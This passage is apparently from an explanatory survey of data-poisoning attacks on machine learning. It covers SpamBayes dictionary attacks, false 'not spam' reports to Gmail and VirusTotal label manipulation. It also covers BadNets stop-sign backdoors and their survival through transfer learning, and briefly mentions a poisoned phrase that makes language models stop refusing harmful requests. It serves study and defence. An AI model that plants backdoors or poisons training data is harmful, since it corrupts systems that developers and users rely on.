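# Data poisoning: attacks on machine learning through untrusted and crowdsourced training data

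## What data poisoning is and where training data comes from

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning model through its training data. An attacker changes or adds training examples to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants, and the developer trains on them without knowing. The standard reference on terms is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) whose current edition dates from March 2025. It traces the first known case to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and later work covered image classifiers, malware detectors and the large language models behind chatbots.

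The attack is possible because few developers make all their own training data. They download data, buy it, pay strangers to label it, or record what their customers do. Any supplier whose honesty the developer cannot verify is an untrusted source, and a model with millions of training examples may have many such sources.

### Training as a sum of losses

A training example is a pair: an input $x$, such as the pixels of a photograph, and a label $y$, such as "cat". The model is a function $f_\theta$ that turns inputs into outputs, and $\theta$ stands for its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. A loss function $\ell$ gives a penalty for each example, small when the output matches the label and large when it does not. Training is the search for the parameters with the smallest total penalty over all $n$ examples:

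$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Language models are also trained on inputs and labels. The input is a stretch of text and the label is the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the labels come from the text itself.

The formula does not account for where an example came from, so a false example adds a term to the sum with the same weight as a true one. At the minimum, a small change in the parameters that lowers the loss on some of the $n$ examples raises it on others by as much. If an attacker adds an example $(x_c, y_c)$, the sum gains the term $\ell(f_\theta(x_c), y_c)$, which upsets this balance and moves the minimum unless the model already fits that example.

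The simplest case is a model that consists of one number, a guess at a price, with squared error as its loss. The best guess is then the average of the recorded prices. If 100 recorded prices average 50 and someone adds one price of 1,060, the best guess rises by a fifth, from 50 to 60 (6,060 / 101).

Most models are harder to push around than an average, and it helps to see what the push depends on. For a smooth loss with a single minimum, the change in the parameters is roughly

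$$\Delta\theta \approx -H^{-1} g$$

where $g$ is the slope of the new example's loss and $H$ is the curvature of the total loss, a measure of how firmly the existing examples hold the parameters in place. Curvature grows with the number of examples, which is why one ordinary mistake among a million does very little. But the grip is uneven. If hardly any clean photograph has a yellow square in its corner, then the parameters that respond to yellow squares in corners affect hardly any of the clean terms, and a handful of poisoned examples can set them almost at will. (For large neural networks, whose loss has many minima, this is only a rough guide.)

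*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) describes a search for the single training example that would do the most damage. A support vector machine is a classifier that draws a boundary between two classes with as wide a margin as it can. The researchers trained theirs on 100 images of handwritten digits, two digits at a time (7 against 1, 9 against 8, and 4 against 0). They copied an image from one class and gave it the other class's label. Then they altered its pixels in small steps, each in the direction that most increased the loss on a separate set of 500 images, and recomputed the classifier after every step. In the runs they show, one such image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the error rate with the mislabeled image before its pixels were altered.

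That figure is somewhat inflated. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), which presents the same experiment, reports that the single images were the best of five attempts from different starting points. Without that selection, reaching the same error rate required control of at least 4–6% of the training data. The attack also assumed knowledge of the training set, which Biggio and colleagues call generally unrealistic, though they suggest that an attacker could use similar data instead. So one example can matter a great deal when it is well chosen and the training set is tiny. The amount of poisoned data needed for a realistic training set varies a lot from case to case.

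### Poisoning and the attacks that resemble it

Several other attacks also end with a model giving a wrong or harmful output. What separates them is the thing the attacker touches.

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model, for instance by adding faint noise to a photograph so that an unpoisoned classifier mislabels it. The model's parameters don't change, so it still classifies unaltered photographs as usual. Poisoning changes the parameters, so its effect lasts as long as the model is in use. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training sets, draws the same contrast.

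Prompt injection also happens at the time of use. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so an attacker can write instructions into text that the model will read, and the model may follow them instead of the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in a document or web page that the system will fetch, without interacting with the model directly. The same web page could be used for data poisoning or prompt injection. If a crawler collects the page for a training set, its text influences the model's parameters and is poison. If a chatbot opens the page while answering a question, the text enters only that conversation and the parameters do not change. Deleting the page prevents further injections from it but does not fix a model that has already trained on it.

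An attacker can also tamper with the model directly, for example by publishing a ready-made model with a hidden behaviour. Developers who download and adapt the model may keep that behaviour in their own versions. Vassilev and colleagues call this model poisoning and distinguish it from data poisoning because the attacker controls the model's parameters rather than its training examples. The distinction is less clear in federated learning, where many devices jointly train one model by sending in parameter updates, because a dishonest participant can either poison its own data or send a crafted update.

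A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger, chosen by the attacker. The attacker first poisons the training data so that the model reacts to the trigger, and later puts the trigger into an input. This takes extra work, but it lets the attacker choose the trigger freely. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) contrasts a backdoor attacker, who can pick whatever is convenient, such as a sticker on a stop sign, with an evasion attacker, who has to find a disturbance that suits the particular input or model.

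### What an attacker controls

Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities that an attacker on a predictive model may have. The attacker may control the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at the time of use, or the source code of the learning program, and may be able to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is more a restriction than a power, because it means the attacker cannot choose the labels of the training examples. Data poisoning requires control of the training data, and a backdoor also requires the ability to alter inputs.

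*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) distinguishes attackers who can change only the labels of training examples, only their content, or both. A crowd worker who tags other people's photographs controls only the labels. Someone who uploads a photograph for others to tag controls only its content, and so must use clean-label poison, whose label will look correct to a human checker. Anyone who controls the label can use mislabelled poison, in which the label is false. This usually takes less effort, because clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to work.

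The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, and it can be measured against the whole training set or against a single class. Suppose an attacker adds 100 images, all labelled "dog", to a training set of 10,000 images in ten equal classes. The poison is then about 1% of the whole set but 9% of the dog class (100 of 1,100). Some researchers count added examples in this way. Others, as in *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), have the attacker replace a fraction of the existing examples, so the set stays the same size. Adding and replacing give similar rates when the rate is low, but confusing the whole set with one class can make an attack seem to need about ten times more or less poison than it does.

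Researchers also make different assumptions about the attacker's knowledge and control over training. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack*, the attacker can manipulate data but has no access to the training procedure, the network's design or the finished model. At the other extreme, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes the attacker knows all the data, the model's design and its parameter values at every step of training. This assumption suits a paper that aims to prove a model safe, because a guarantee against an attacker who knows everything also covers weaker attackers. An attack that needs such knowledge to succeed is weaker evidence of danger than one that works without it.

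### What an attacker wants

The crudest aim is to make the model so bad overall that people stop relying on it, which is called an availability attack. Flipping labels at random can do this, but it may require corrupting a large share of the data, and anyone who monitors the model's accuracy will notice the drop.

A targeted attack aims at a few chosen inputs. For example, the attacker may want a malware detector to pass one particular file but otherwise work as before. This is easy if the attacker controls the labels, since a few similar files labeled "harmless" may be enough. Research has therefore concentrated on clean-label attacks, in which the attacker does not control the labels.

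With a backdoor, the attacker does not have to choose the inputs in advance. The attacker wants the model to mistake any input from one class (the source class) for another (the target class) whenever the input contains the trigger. For language models, the target can be a behaviour instead of a class. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which a poisoned word or phrase in a request makes a model stop refusing harmful requests in general.

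### How outside data gets in

Attackers rarely need to break into a system to poison its training data. Biggio and colleagues observed that attackers usually cannot reach an existing training database but can often supply new data to it. Their example was malware research, where public repositories and decoy computers collect malicious programs for training, and malware writers can send in specially prepared ones.

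Crowd labelling is the most direct way for untrusted data to enter a training set. Developers post images or sentences on a marketplace such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where anonymous workers label them for small sums. Developers can limit a careless or hostile worker's influence by asking several people to label each item. Companies also train models on user behaviour. Chen and colleagues mention Yelp reviews, tweets, satisfaction ratings, purchase histories and web traffic, none of which requires the user to be sincere. Industrial systems similarly learn from sensor data. The case for assuming that an attacker might control a large share of the data is strongest there, because whoever compromises the sensors controls a whole stream of measurements.

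Language models made web crawls a major source of training data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters would need about 11 trillion tokens of text to use computing power most efficiently. No staff could read that much, so developers collect it automatically from web pages that outsiders can write and sometimes change before the crawler arrives. They use this text for pretraining, the first stage of training, on very large text collections. The later stage, fine-tuning, uses smaller, selected datasets. Much of this data comes from contractors and volunteers, who write example answers or say which of two answers they prefer. At this stage, a dishonest contributor's examples are mixed with far fewer honest ones than in pretraining.

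A developer may also buy a dataset from a vendor or download one that a university released years ago. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists open datasets and third-party vendors, along with web scraping, as entry points for poisoned data. A developer who uses such a dataset takes on every untrusted source that the original collector used, often without a list of them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, describes vetting such outside material in full as impractical for any single organisation.

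Opportunities to poison training data do not prove that attackers use them. Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning as difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training, and they list only a few documented incidents.

### Why an ordinary test misses a backdoor

Before releasing a model, developers normally test it on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled examples they kept out of training. This catches availability attacks but is close to useless against backdoors.

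Suppose a developer trains two models to sort photographs into cats and dogs. The first learns from clean data, and the second learns from data in which an attacker has put a small yellow square on some cat photographs and labelled them "dog". The developer then tests both models on 1,000 photographs, 500 of each animal, none of which has a yellow square.

| Test | Clean model | Backdoored model |
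|---|---|---|
| 500 clean cats, number right | 485 | 485 |
| 500 clean dogs, number right | 485 | 485 |
| Clean accuracy | 97% | 97% |
| The same 500 cats with a yellow square, number called "dog" | 17 | 490 |

The developer sees the first three rows, but only someone who knows about the yellow square can produce the fourth. That row gives the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For the backdoored model, it is 98% (490 of 500).

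The attacker wants the backdoored model to score the same as a clean one. Chen and colleagues' formal definition requires the two models to return the same answer on every input without the trigger. They would then get the same accuracy on any test made up of clean photographs, however large, and the same value of any other statistic computed from their answers. Real networks meet the definition only approximately, but two training runs on clean data might also differ by a few photographs in a thousand.

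A network can learn both tasks at once because training minimizes the sum of the losses on all the examples. Telling cats from dogs lowers the loss on the clean examples, and outputting "dog" when a yellow square is present lowers the loss on the poisoned ones. The two tasks barely conflict because the clean photographs contain no yellow squares, and a large network has enough capacity for both.

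The problem is worse if the developer makes the test set by setting aside a random part of the same collected data. If 1% of the collection is poisoned, about 10 of 1,000 test photographs would show cats with yellow squares and carry the label "dog". The backdoored model labels these photographs "dog", which counts as correct, while a clean model labels them "cat", which counts as wrong, so the test slightly favours the backdoored model.

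A developer trying to guess the trigger would have many possibilities to test. On a 32-by-32-pixel image, black-and-white patches of three by three pixels alone give 460,800 candidates (512 patterns in 900 positions). A tester could try all of those given enough time, but triggers can also have other sizes, colours and shapes, or be physical objects such as sunglasses, which researchers have used against face recognition. For text, *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists single tokens, whole sentences and writing styles among the known triggers.

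Even when a test finds a feature that reliably flips a model's answer, it may be hard to tell whether somebody planted it. Reese and colleagues found that models develop similar weaknesses without an attacker when they learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. The fault is worth repairing either way, but the developer has to go back to the training data to find out which it is.

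## Spam filters trained on hostile email

An availability attack tries to make a model too unreliable to use, whereas a backdoored model passes ordinary tests so that people keep using it. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) gave an early full demonstration of an availability attack on a real learning system, SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time. Every attack message was spam and was labeled as spam, so the damage came from the words in the messages.

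SpamBayes sorts mail into spam, legitimate mail (known as "ham") and "unsure". Nelson and colleagues consider an organisation that filters everyone's mail with one copy of SpamBayes and retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly, on the mail that has arrived. Anyone who can email the organisation can then add to its training data. They assume that the attacker can write the body of a message but not its header, and that the attacker's messages always enter the training set labelled as spam. They expect that an attacker who could get messages labelled as ham would be more dangerous.

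### How the filter scores a word

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives every token a score between 0 (typical of ham) and 1 (typical of spam). The raw score of a word $w$ is

$$P_S(w) = \frac{r_S(w)}{r_S(w) + r_H(w)}$$

Here $r_S(w)$ is the share of spam messages in the training set that contain the word $w$, and $r_H(w)$ is the share of ham messages that do. A message counts once, however often it repeats the word.

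Suppose the training set has 1,000 messages of each kind, and the word "tender" appears in 20 ham messages and 1 spam message. Its raw score is 1/21, or about 0.05, so it is good evidence of ham. An attacker now sends 20 messages containing "tender", and the organisation correctly labels them as spam. There are now 1,020 spam messages, 21 of them with the word:

$$P_S(w) = \frac{21/1020}{21/1020 + 20/1000} \approx \frac{0.0206}{0.0206 + 0.0200} \approx 0.51$$

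The attacker has supplied about 1% of the training set, and the word is no longer evidence of either spam or legitimate email. SpamBayes ignores tokens that score between 0.4 and 0.6, so it leaves this word out of its calculation. Of the remaining tokens, it uses at most 150 per message, choosing those that score furthest from 0.5.

Rarer words move further. A word that appears in one ham message and no spam has a raw score of 0, and the same 20 attack messages raise it to 0.95. SpamBayes has some protection against conclusions from so few messages, since it mixes the raw score with a prior guess $x$:

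$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s + N(w)}\, x + \frac{N(w)}{s + N(w)}\, P_S(w)$$

$N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word, and $s$ sets the weight of the guess. With $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$ (illustrative values), the rare word's score rises from 0.25 to 0.93. The guess reduces the effect of one odd message, but 20 messages outweigh it.

The filter then combines the scores of the $n$ tokens it has selected from a message $E$:

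$$I(E) = \frac{1 + H(E) - S(E)}{2}, \qquad H(E) = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2 \sum_{w} \log f(w)\Big)$$

The function $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom, a standard tool for combining evidence. $S(E)$ is the same as $H(E)$ with $1 - f(w)$ in place of $f(w)$. When most tokens score high, $H$ is near 1 and $S$ near 0, so $I$ is near 1. By default, SpamBayes classifies a message as ham if $I$ is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as unsure in between. A message with five tokens at 0.07 and five at 0.93 has equal $H$ and $S$, so it scores 0.5. An attacker who flips the scores of half the telling words in a legitimate message can therefore move it out of the ham category.

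### An attack on all mail

Raising the score of one word never lowers the score of a message, and adding a word to an attack message does not weaken the effect of the others. The attacker therefore does best to include every word that the victim's correspondents might use. Nelson and colleagues approximated this with a dictionary, and called it a dictionary attack. One version contained the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary. Another contained the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of public discussion groups, including slang and common misspellings. The researchers also simulated an ideal attack that covered all possible words.

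The experiments used a public collection of 92,189 messages that draws on the energy company Enron's archives. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages at a time, half of them spam, and tested it on held-out messages. With 101 Usenet attack messages, or 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The Aspell version did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings, while the ideal attack quickly made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam. Few people would keep a filter that hides a third of their real mail. Once they switch it off, they see the spammer's advertisements again, which gives the spammer a reason to attack.

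Attack emails that make up 1% of training messages make up a far larger share of the text. At 2% of messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as the entire original training set, or some 86% of all the text. Each attack message was about as long as a novel. This length did not give any single word more weight, because SpamBayes scores a word by counting messages, but it would make the attack easy to notice. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, suggested limiting the number of tokens that the filter learns from each message. He also pointed out that a very similar attack had been public since 2004 and that he had not seen spammers use it since. The review *Machine Learning for E-mail Spam Filtering* (2016) credits Stern and colleagues with showing in 2004 that injecting common English words into spam made SpamBayes perform worse.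 The 2008 experiments are therefore better evidence of a weakness in the learning rule than of a danger to the filter's users that year.

### An attack on one expected message

The same method can block a particular message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a customer from reading a rival's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the rival's name, its products and the names of its employees. The filter learns to treat those words as signs of spam, so it can block the bid when it arrives. This focused attack needs far fewer words than a dictionary attack, and most other mail still arrives, so the victim has little reason to suspect anything.

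To test the attack, the researchers built an inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam, and randomly chose 20 legitimate messages as targets. They assumed the attacker had a fixed probability of guessing each word in a target, and added 300 attack messages containing the guessed words. (The paper describes the 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.) Guessing 30% of the words changed the classification of 60% of the targets, and a well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. These percentages are rough because they come from only 20 targets.

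Partial guesses work because including a word in the attack raises its score much more than leaving it out lowers it. In the example above, "tender" rises from 0.05 to 0.51 if the attacker includes it. If the attacker leaves it out, the 20 extra spam messages lower its score only from 0.048 to 0.047. Nelson and colleagues saw the same imbalance when they compared the scores of individual words before and after an attack.

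Checking labels does not help against either attack because the messages really are spam and are correctly labeled, which makes them clean-label poison. The attacker exploits the fact that a person judges the message as a whole, while the filter uses the label to learn about each word separately.

### Rejecting messages that lower accuracy

Even if the labels are correct, a defender can measure how each message affects the filter. Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence that does this, called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI). The defender draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing pool, trains one filter on the 20 and another on the 20 plus the candidate message, and compares their errors on the 50. The defender does this five times with fresh samples, averages the results, and rejects the candidate if it significantly increases errors.

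The training sets are deliberately small because one message in 21 has a visible effect that it would not have among 10,000. In a test with 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, each attack message reduced the number of correctly recognised ham messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cut-off between those values would have caught every attack message in the test without rejecting any ordinary spam.

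The same group later ran a larger test, in which RONI again caught every dictionary attack message but also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. The filter's accuracy on ham fell from 97% to 95%, although it recognised more spam than before. Training took about a hundred times as long with their unoptimised program, because every new message required several rounds of training and testing. Chen and colleagues consider this kind of defence infeasible for deep neural networks, where a single training run already takes a lot of computation and the number of runs grows with the size of the dataset.

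RONI also needs a pool of mail that the attacker has not poisoned. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) distinguishes retraining a working filter, where the old messages are clean and only the new batch may be poisoned, from training a filter for the first time, where attack messages, if there are any, could be anywhere in the spam. The paper offers a defence for both cases and describes it as the first known to succeed in the second.

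RONI mostly failed against the focused attack. A message crafted to block one future bid does little harm to the filter's accuracy on the validation set, because none of the mail there resembles the bid. In the later test, RONI removed only 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. Even then, the filter still failed to classify 79% of the targets as ham.

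Backdoors are the extreme case of this weakness. If the validation photographs have no yellow squares, training on a photograph of a cat with a yellow square, labelled "dog", hardly changes the measured accuracy, so RONI accepts the photograph. Chen and colleagues rule out such defences against backdoors because the developer has no data with the trigger.

Nelson and colleagues tried one other defence, which recalculates the filter's two cut-offs from the data instead of leaving them at 0.15 and 0.9. They reasoned that a dictionary attack raises the scores of ham and spam alike, so the two might still be separable at higher scores. With the new cut-offs, the filter never labelled ham as spam, but it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even when only 1% of the inbox was poison.

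### False reports to Gmail

Large mail providers train their spam filters on users' reports of what is and isn't spam, so spammers can influence the labels as well as the messages. Bursztein (2018), who led Google's anti-abuse research team, reports in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly report huge numbers of spam messages to Gmail as "not spam". He counts at least four large attempts to mislead the filter between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not give the number of false reports or say whether any of the attempts got more spam into people's inboxes.

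These reports are meant to let spam through. They mislabel messages, whereas the poison messages in the SpamBayes attacks were correctly labelled. The SpamBayes formula shows why the reports could be effective, although Gmail uses a combination of more complex systems. A word that appears in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 2 of 1,000 ham messages has a raw score of 0.99. If false reports move 100 of those spam messages to the ham side, the score falls to 0.55. Each false report lowers the score in two ways, by removing one example from the spam count and adding one to the ham count.

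Spammers also targeted services other than Gmail. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) had already described spammers who used compromised webmail accounts to cast "not spam" votes.

Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples any one user or internet address can contribute, or giving less weight to each further report from the same source. He also advises developers to run a new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic and look for large changes. Finally, he recommends requiring the new classifier to pass a test on a curated set of attacks and normal messages before release. This last check resembles RONI but takes much less computation because it tests a whole model at once. Like RONI, it can reveal only damage that affects the messages in the test set.

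### Recent evidence from spam and malware

Newer research on poisoned spam filters is scarce, and some of it uses the word "poisoning" loosely. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, report that filters built on the language models GPT-2 and BERT are susceptible to data poisoning. They trained a filter on one collection of messages and tested it on another. They planted no examples, so the result concerns a mismatch between datasets and tells us little about attackers.

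*Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) studies an attacker who can delete and duplicate training messages but does not write new ones. The attacker tries to make a word that signals spam in text messages, such as "your", look like a sign of legitimate messages. Most of the changes in the attack deleted spam containing the word or duplicated legitimate messages containing it. This requires access to the stored training set, a much stronger assumption than the ability to send someone an email.

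Malware detectors face a similar problem, and there is more evidence on them. Malware changes constantly, so developers have to retrain their detectors, and *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) identifies external and crowdsourced threat feeds as a way for attackers to introduce poisoned data. Availability attacks have also worked in this field, at least in experiments. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) describes an earlier attack on Malheur, a program that sorts malware into groups. When crafted samples made up 5% of the data, Malheur merged all 40 groups into one.

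The most detailed recent experiment, *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), targets the source of the labels. Developers of malware detectors often take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with more than 70 antivirus programs. Anyone can upload a file, and an antivirus verdict may depend on a few bytes. The researchers overwrite those bytes in a malicious file so that antivirus programs label it harmless, or insert such bytes into a harmless program so that antivirus programs label it malicious. A learned detector computes its features from much more of the file, so the altered copy has almost the same features as the original. Training on many of these mislabeled copies leads the detector to misjudge the original file.

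Yang and colleagues ran 13 antivirus programs as a stand-in for VirusTotal and trained eight kinds of detector on the resulting labels. They chose 60 target files, half of them malicious, and added 100 altered copies of each. The copies of any one target made up 0.06% of the training set, and the copies of all 60 made up 3.7%. On average, the detectors misclassified 92% of the targets, compared with 56% when there were five copies per target. On clean files, the average F1 score, which combines missed malware and false alarms, fell by at most 0.15 percentage points. Even with the best of six defences, the attack succeeded 82% of the time.

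On the real VirusTotal, the attack made harmless programs look malicious but did not make malware look harmless. The altered harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 26, well above the ten or so at which dataset builders commonly label a file malicious. A company could in principle use this to get a competitor's software blocked, much as the contractor blocks a rival's bid. The altered malware went from 52 detections to 29, still enough for a "malicious" label. Yang and colleagues put the altered files into the training set themselves. A real attacker would depend on a developer collecting them, and the experiment does not measure how likely that is.

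Whether altered malware harms a detector trained on it depends on how the files are labelled. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) sets up an experiment in which a separate classifier labels the files before they enter the training set. If the classifier labels every file malicious, the detector trains on difficult examples, which is a common way to make a model more robust. If it labels them all harmless, they poison the training data.

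## The street-sign classifier that misread stop signs

Yang and colleagues had to choose their 60 target files before they poisoned the malware detectors. With a backdoor, the attacker can choose targets after training. The best-known example is a traffic-sign classifier that labels stop signs with a yellow sticker as speed-limit signs. It comes from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the earliest papers on backdoors in neural networks.

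The paper is mainly about outsourced training. Training a large network takes a lot of computing power, so a customer may send the data and the network's design to a cloud provider, which returns the trained parameters. The customer tests the network on held-out data and accepts it if it is accurate enough. Gu and colleagues asked what a dishonest provider could hide in a network that passes this test.

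The customer has fixed the network's design, so the provider has to fit both the customer's task and the detection of the trigger into the parameters of one ordinary network. If the provider could choose the design, it could easily use one network for the task, another to detect the trigger, and a final layer to select between their outputs.

### Two sets of labels for the same digits

The researchers began with handwritten digits and a small convolutional network, which detects shapes by sliding small filters over an image. The network classified 99.5% of clean test digits correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. That corner is dark in every clean image, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor by accident.

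The researchers copied a random selection of the training images, added the trigger to the copies and gave the copies the labels they wanted. Then they retrained the network on both the originals and the copies. A clean image of a 7 stayed in the training set with the label "7", while its copy, with one extra bright pixel, might carry the label "3". The two images are otherwise identical, so the network can fit both labels only by responding to the pixel.

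Gu and colleagues tried all 90 pairs of source and target digits. At most 0.09% of triggered images failed to get the attacker's label. The error rate on clean images rose by no more than 0.17 percentage points, and for some pairs it fell slightly. In a harder version, the attacker's label for each triggered digit was the next digit up, so a 1 became a 2. The network learned both the true labels and the attacker's, and the pixel determined which it gave. It failed to give the attacker's label to 0.56% of triggered images and mislabelled 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for the unpoisoned network.

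The attack worked when triggered images made up 10% of the training set, a large share by later standards. Adding more made the backdoor more reliable but increased errors on clean images. In some runs, the researchers had to change training settings, such as the step size, before training would converge, which a dishonest provider can do but someone who only contributes data cannot.

### From digits to stop signs

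The traffic-sign system was Faster R-CNN, a detector that finds regions of a photograph that may contain a sign and then classifies each region. Gu and colleagues used 8,612 images of US signs, with a recorded box around each sign. Their detector distinguished stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. It did not read the number on a speed-limit sign, so the attack made it label stop signs as speed-limit signs without specifying a speed.

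The researchers made three poisoned detectors, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers. Each trigger was about the size of a Post-it note and sat at the bottom of the sign. The researchers used the recorded boxes to place the trigger on the sign and scale it to the sign's size. The data did not include the angle of each sign, so they could not tilt the trigger to match.

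The poisoned detectors classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs, 94.2% of those with the bomb and 93.7% of those with the flower. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned detector. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell more than the average, from 88.3% to 82.9% with the yellow square and to 76.3% with the bomb. A customer with an unpoisoned detector for comparison might have noticed the larger drop, but a customer who outsources training may not have one.

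Part of the effect could come from covering some of the sign. Another experiment, in which the yellow square led to a random wrong label, makes it possible to check this. The unpoisoned detector correctly classified 82.0% of signs with the square, 8 points below its score on clean signs. The poisoned detector correctly classified only 1.3%, so almost all of the loss came from the poisoning.

The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The poisoned detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This figure is the detector's score for one photograph, not an estimate of how often the attack would work on the road.

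### Units that respond only to the trigger

To see how the detector recognised the trigger, Gu and colleagues looked at its activations, the numbers that its units output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations and passes it through a simple function:

$$a_i = \phi(w_i\, a_{i-1} + b_i)$$

Here $a_i$ contains the activations of layer $i$, $w_i$ and $b_i$ are parameters set in training, and $\phi$ is a function that replaces negative values with zero. The researchers averaged the activations of the last convolutional layer over clean images and over triggered images, then subtracted one average from the other. Three groups of units were active only when the trigger was present, and the trigger did not change the activations of the other units.

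The researchers had found filters for the trigger in the first layer of the digit network. They found none in the sign detector, probably because signs and their stickers appear at many sizes and angles. A layer that detects edges and patches of colour cannot recognise all those versions on its own, so the detector may build up its response over several layers.

These units output almost nothing on clean images, which is why clean examples have so little effect on the backdoor. Activation clustering, which its developers later tested on a smaller sign dataset, searches a poisoned training set for a similar difference in activations.

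### What survives retraining on Swedish signs

Developers often adapt an existing network instead of training a new one, a practice called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues tested whether a backdoor would survive it. In their scenario, the victim downloads the poisoned US detector and adapts it to five classes of Swedish signs. The victim keeps the convolutional layers, which detect general shapes, and retrains the last three layers from scratch on clean Swedish images.

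| Swedish network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted from an honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Adapted from the poisoned US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Same, trigger units strengthened 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Same, trigger units strengthened 100 times | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The network adapted from the poisoned detector was slightly more accurate on clean signs than the one adapted from an unpoisoned detector, but the trigger reduced its accuracy by 13.3 points, compared with only 2.5 points for the other network. The backdoor therefore survived in a weaker form. It made the Swedish network less accurate but did not make it output a class of the attacker's choice.

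The likely reason is that the trigger units were in the part of the network that the victim kept. Training changes a unit's outgoing weights only when the unit is active. Clean Swedish signs hardly activate the trigger units, so their outgoing weights would stay close to their random starting values. When a trigger appears, the units send strong signals through those weights and disturb the result.

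The abstract of *BadNets* gives a larger figure that other writers often quote, a 25% average drop in accuracy after transfer. To get that drop, the researchers multiplied the weights leading into the trigger units by 20 before handing over the US network. Accuracy on triggered signs then fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the clean network's 70.2%. With poisoned training alone, it was 61.6%. Someone who can only add training examples cannot edit weights, so the 25-point figure describes model poisoning.

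Adapting downloaded networks was already common in 2017. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of ready-made networks, and found that one model's file no longer matched its published checksum, a number used to check whether a file has changed. None of the 24 comments on the model mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected an innocent update, but the case suggests that many users would not notice if a file had been substituted.

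### An attacker who supplies only data

The *BadNets* experiments mostly used poisoned examples, but the imagined attacker could change anything in the training process. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calls this full control. An attacker with partial control may influence the data, but an honest developer trains the network. Most untrusted sources of training data, such as crowd workers and web pages, give an attacker partial control at best.

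Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor with only partial control of training. (This is not the group behind activation clustering.) Their attacker does not know the network's design and has never seen the rest of the training data, but can add a few examples and choose their labels. The researchers had in mind an insider on a data-collection team who wants a face-recognition system to mistake an intruder for a colleague with building access.

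They used around 600,000 images of 1,283 people, taken from YouTube videos. They split the images into separate sets for training, making the poison and testing, so the simulated attacker did not use any of the victim's images. An attack counted as successful only if the network named the target person with a probability above 85%.

The smallest attack used one photograph as its trigger. The researchers made five copies with slight random noise and labelled them as somebody else. In all ten trials, the network then gave that false name to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. The attack needed only five images in 600,000, but a slightly noisy copy is much easier to recognise than a new photograph of the same person.

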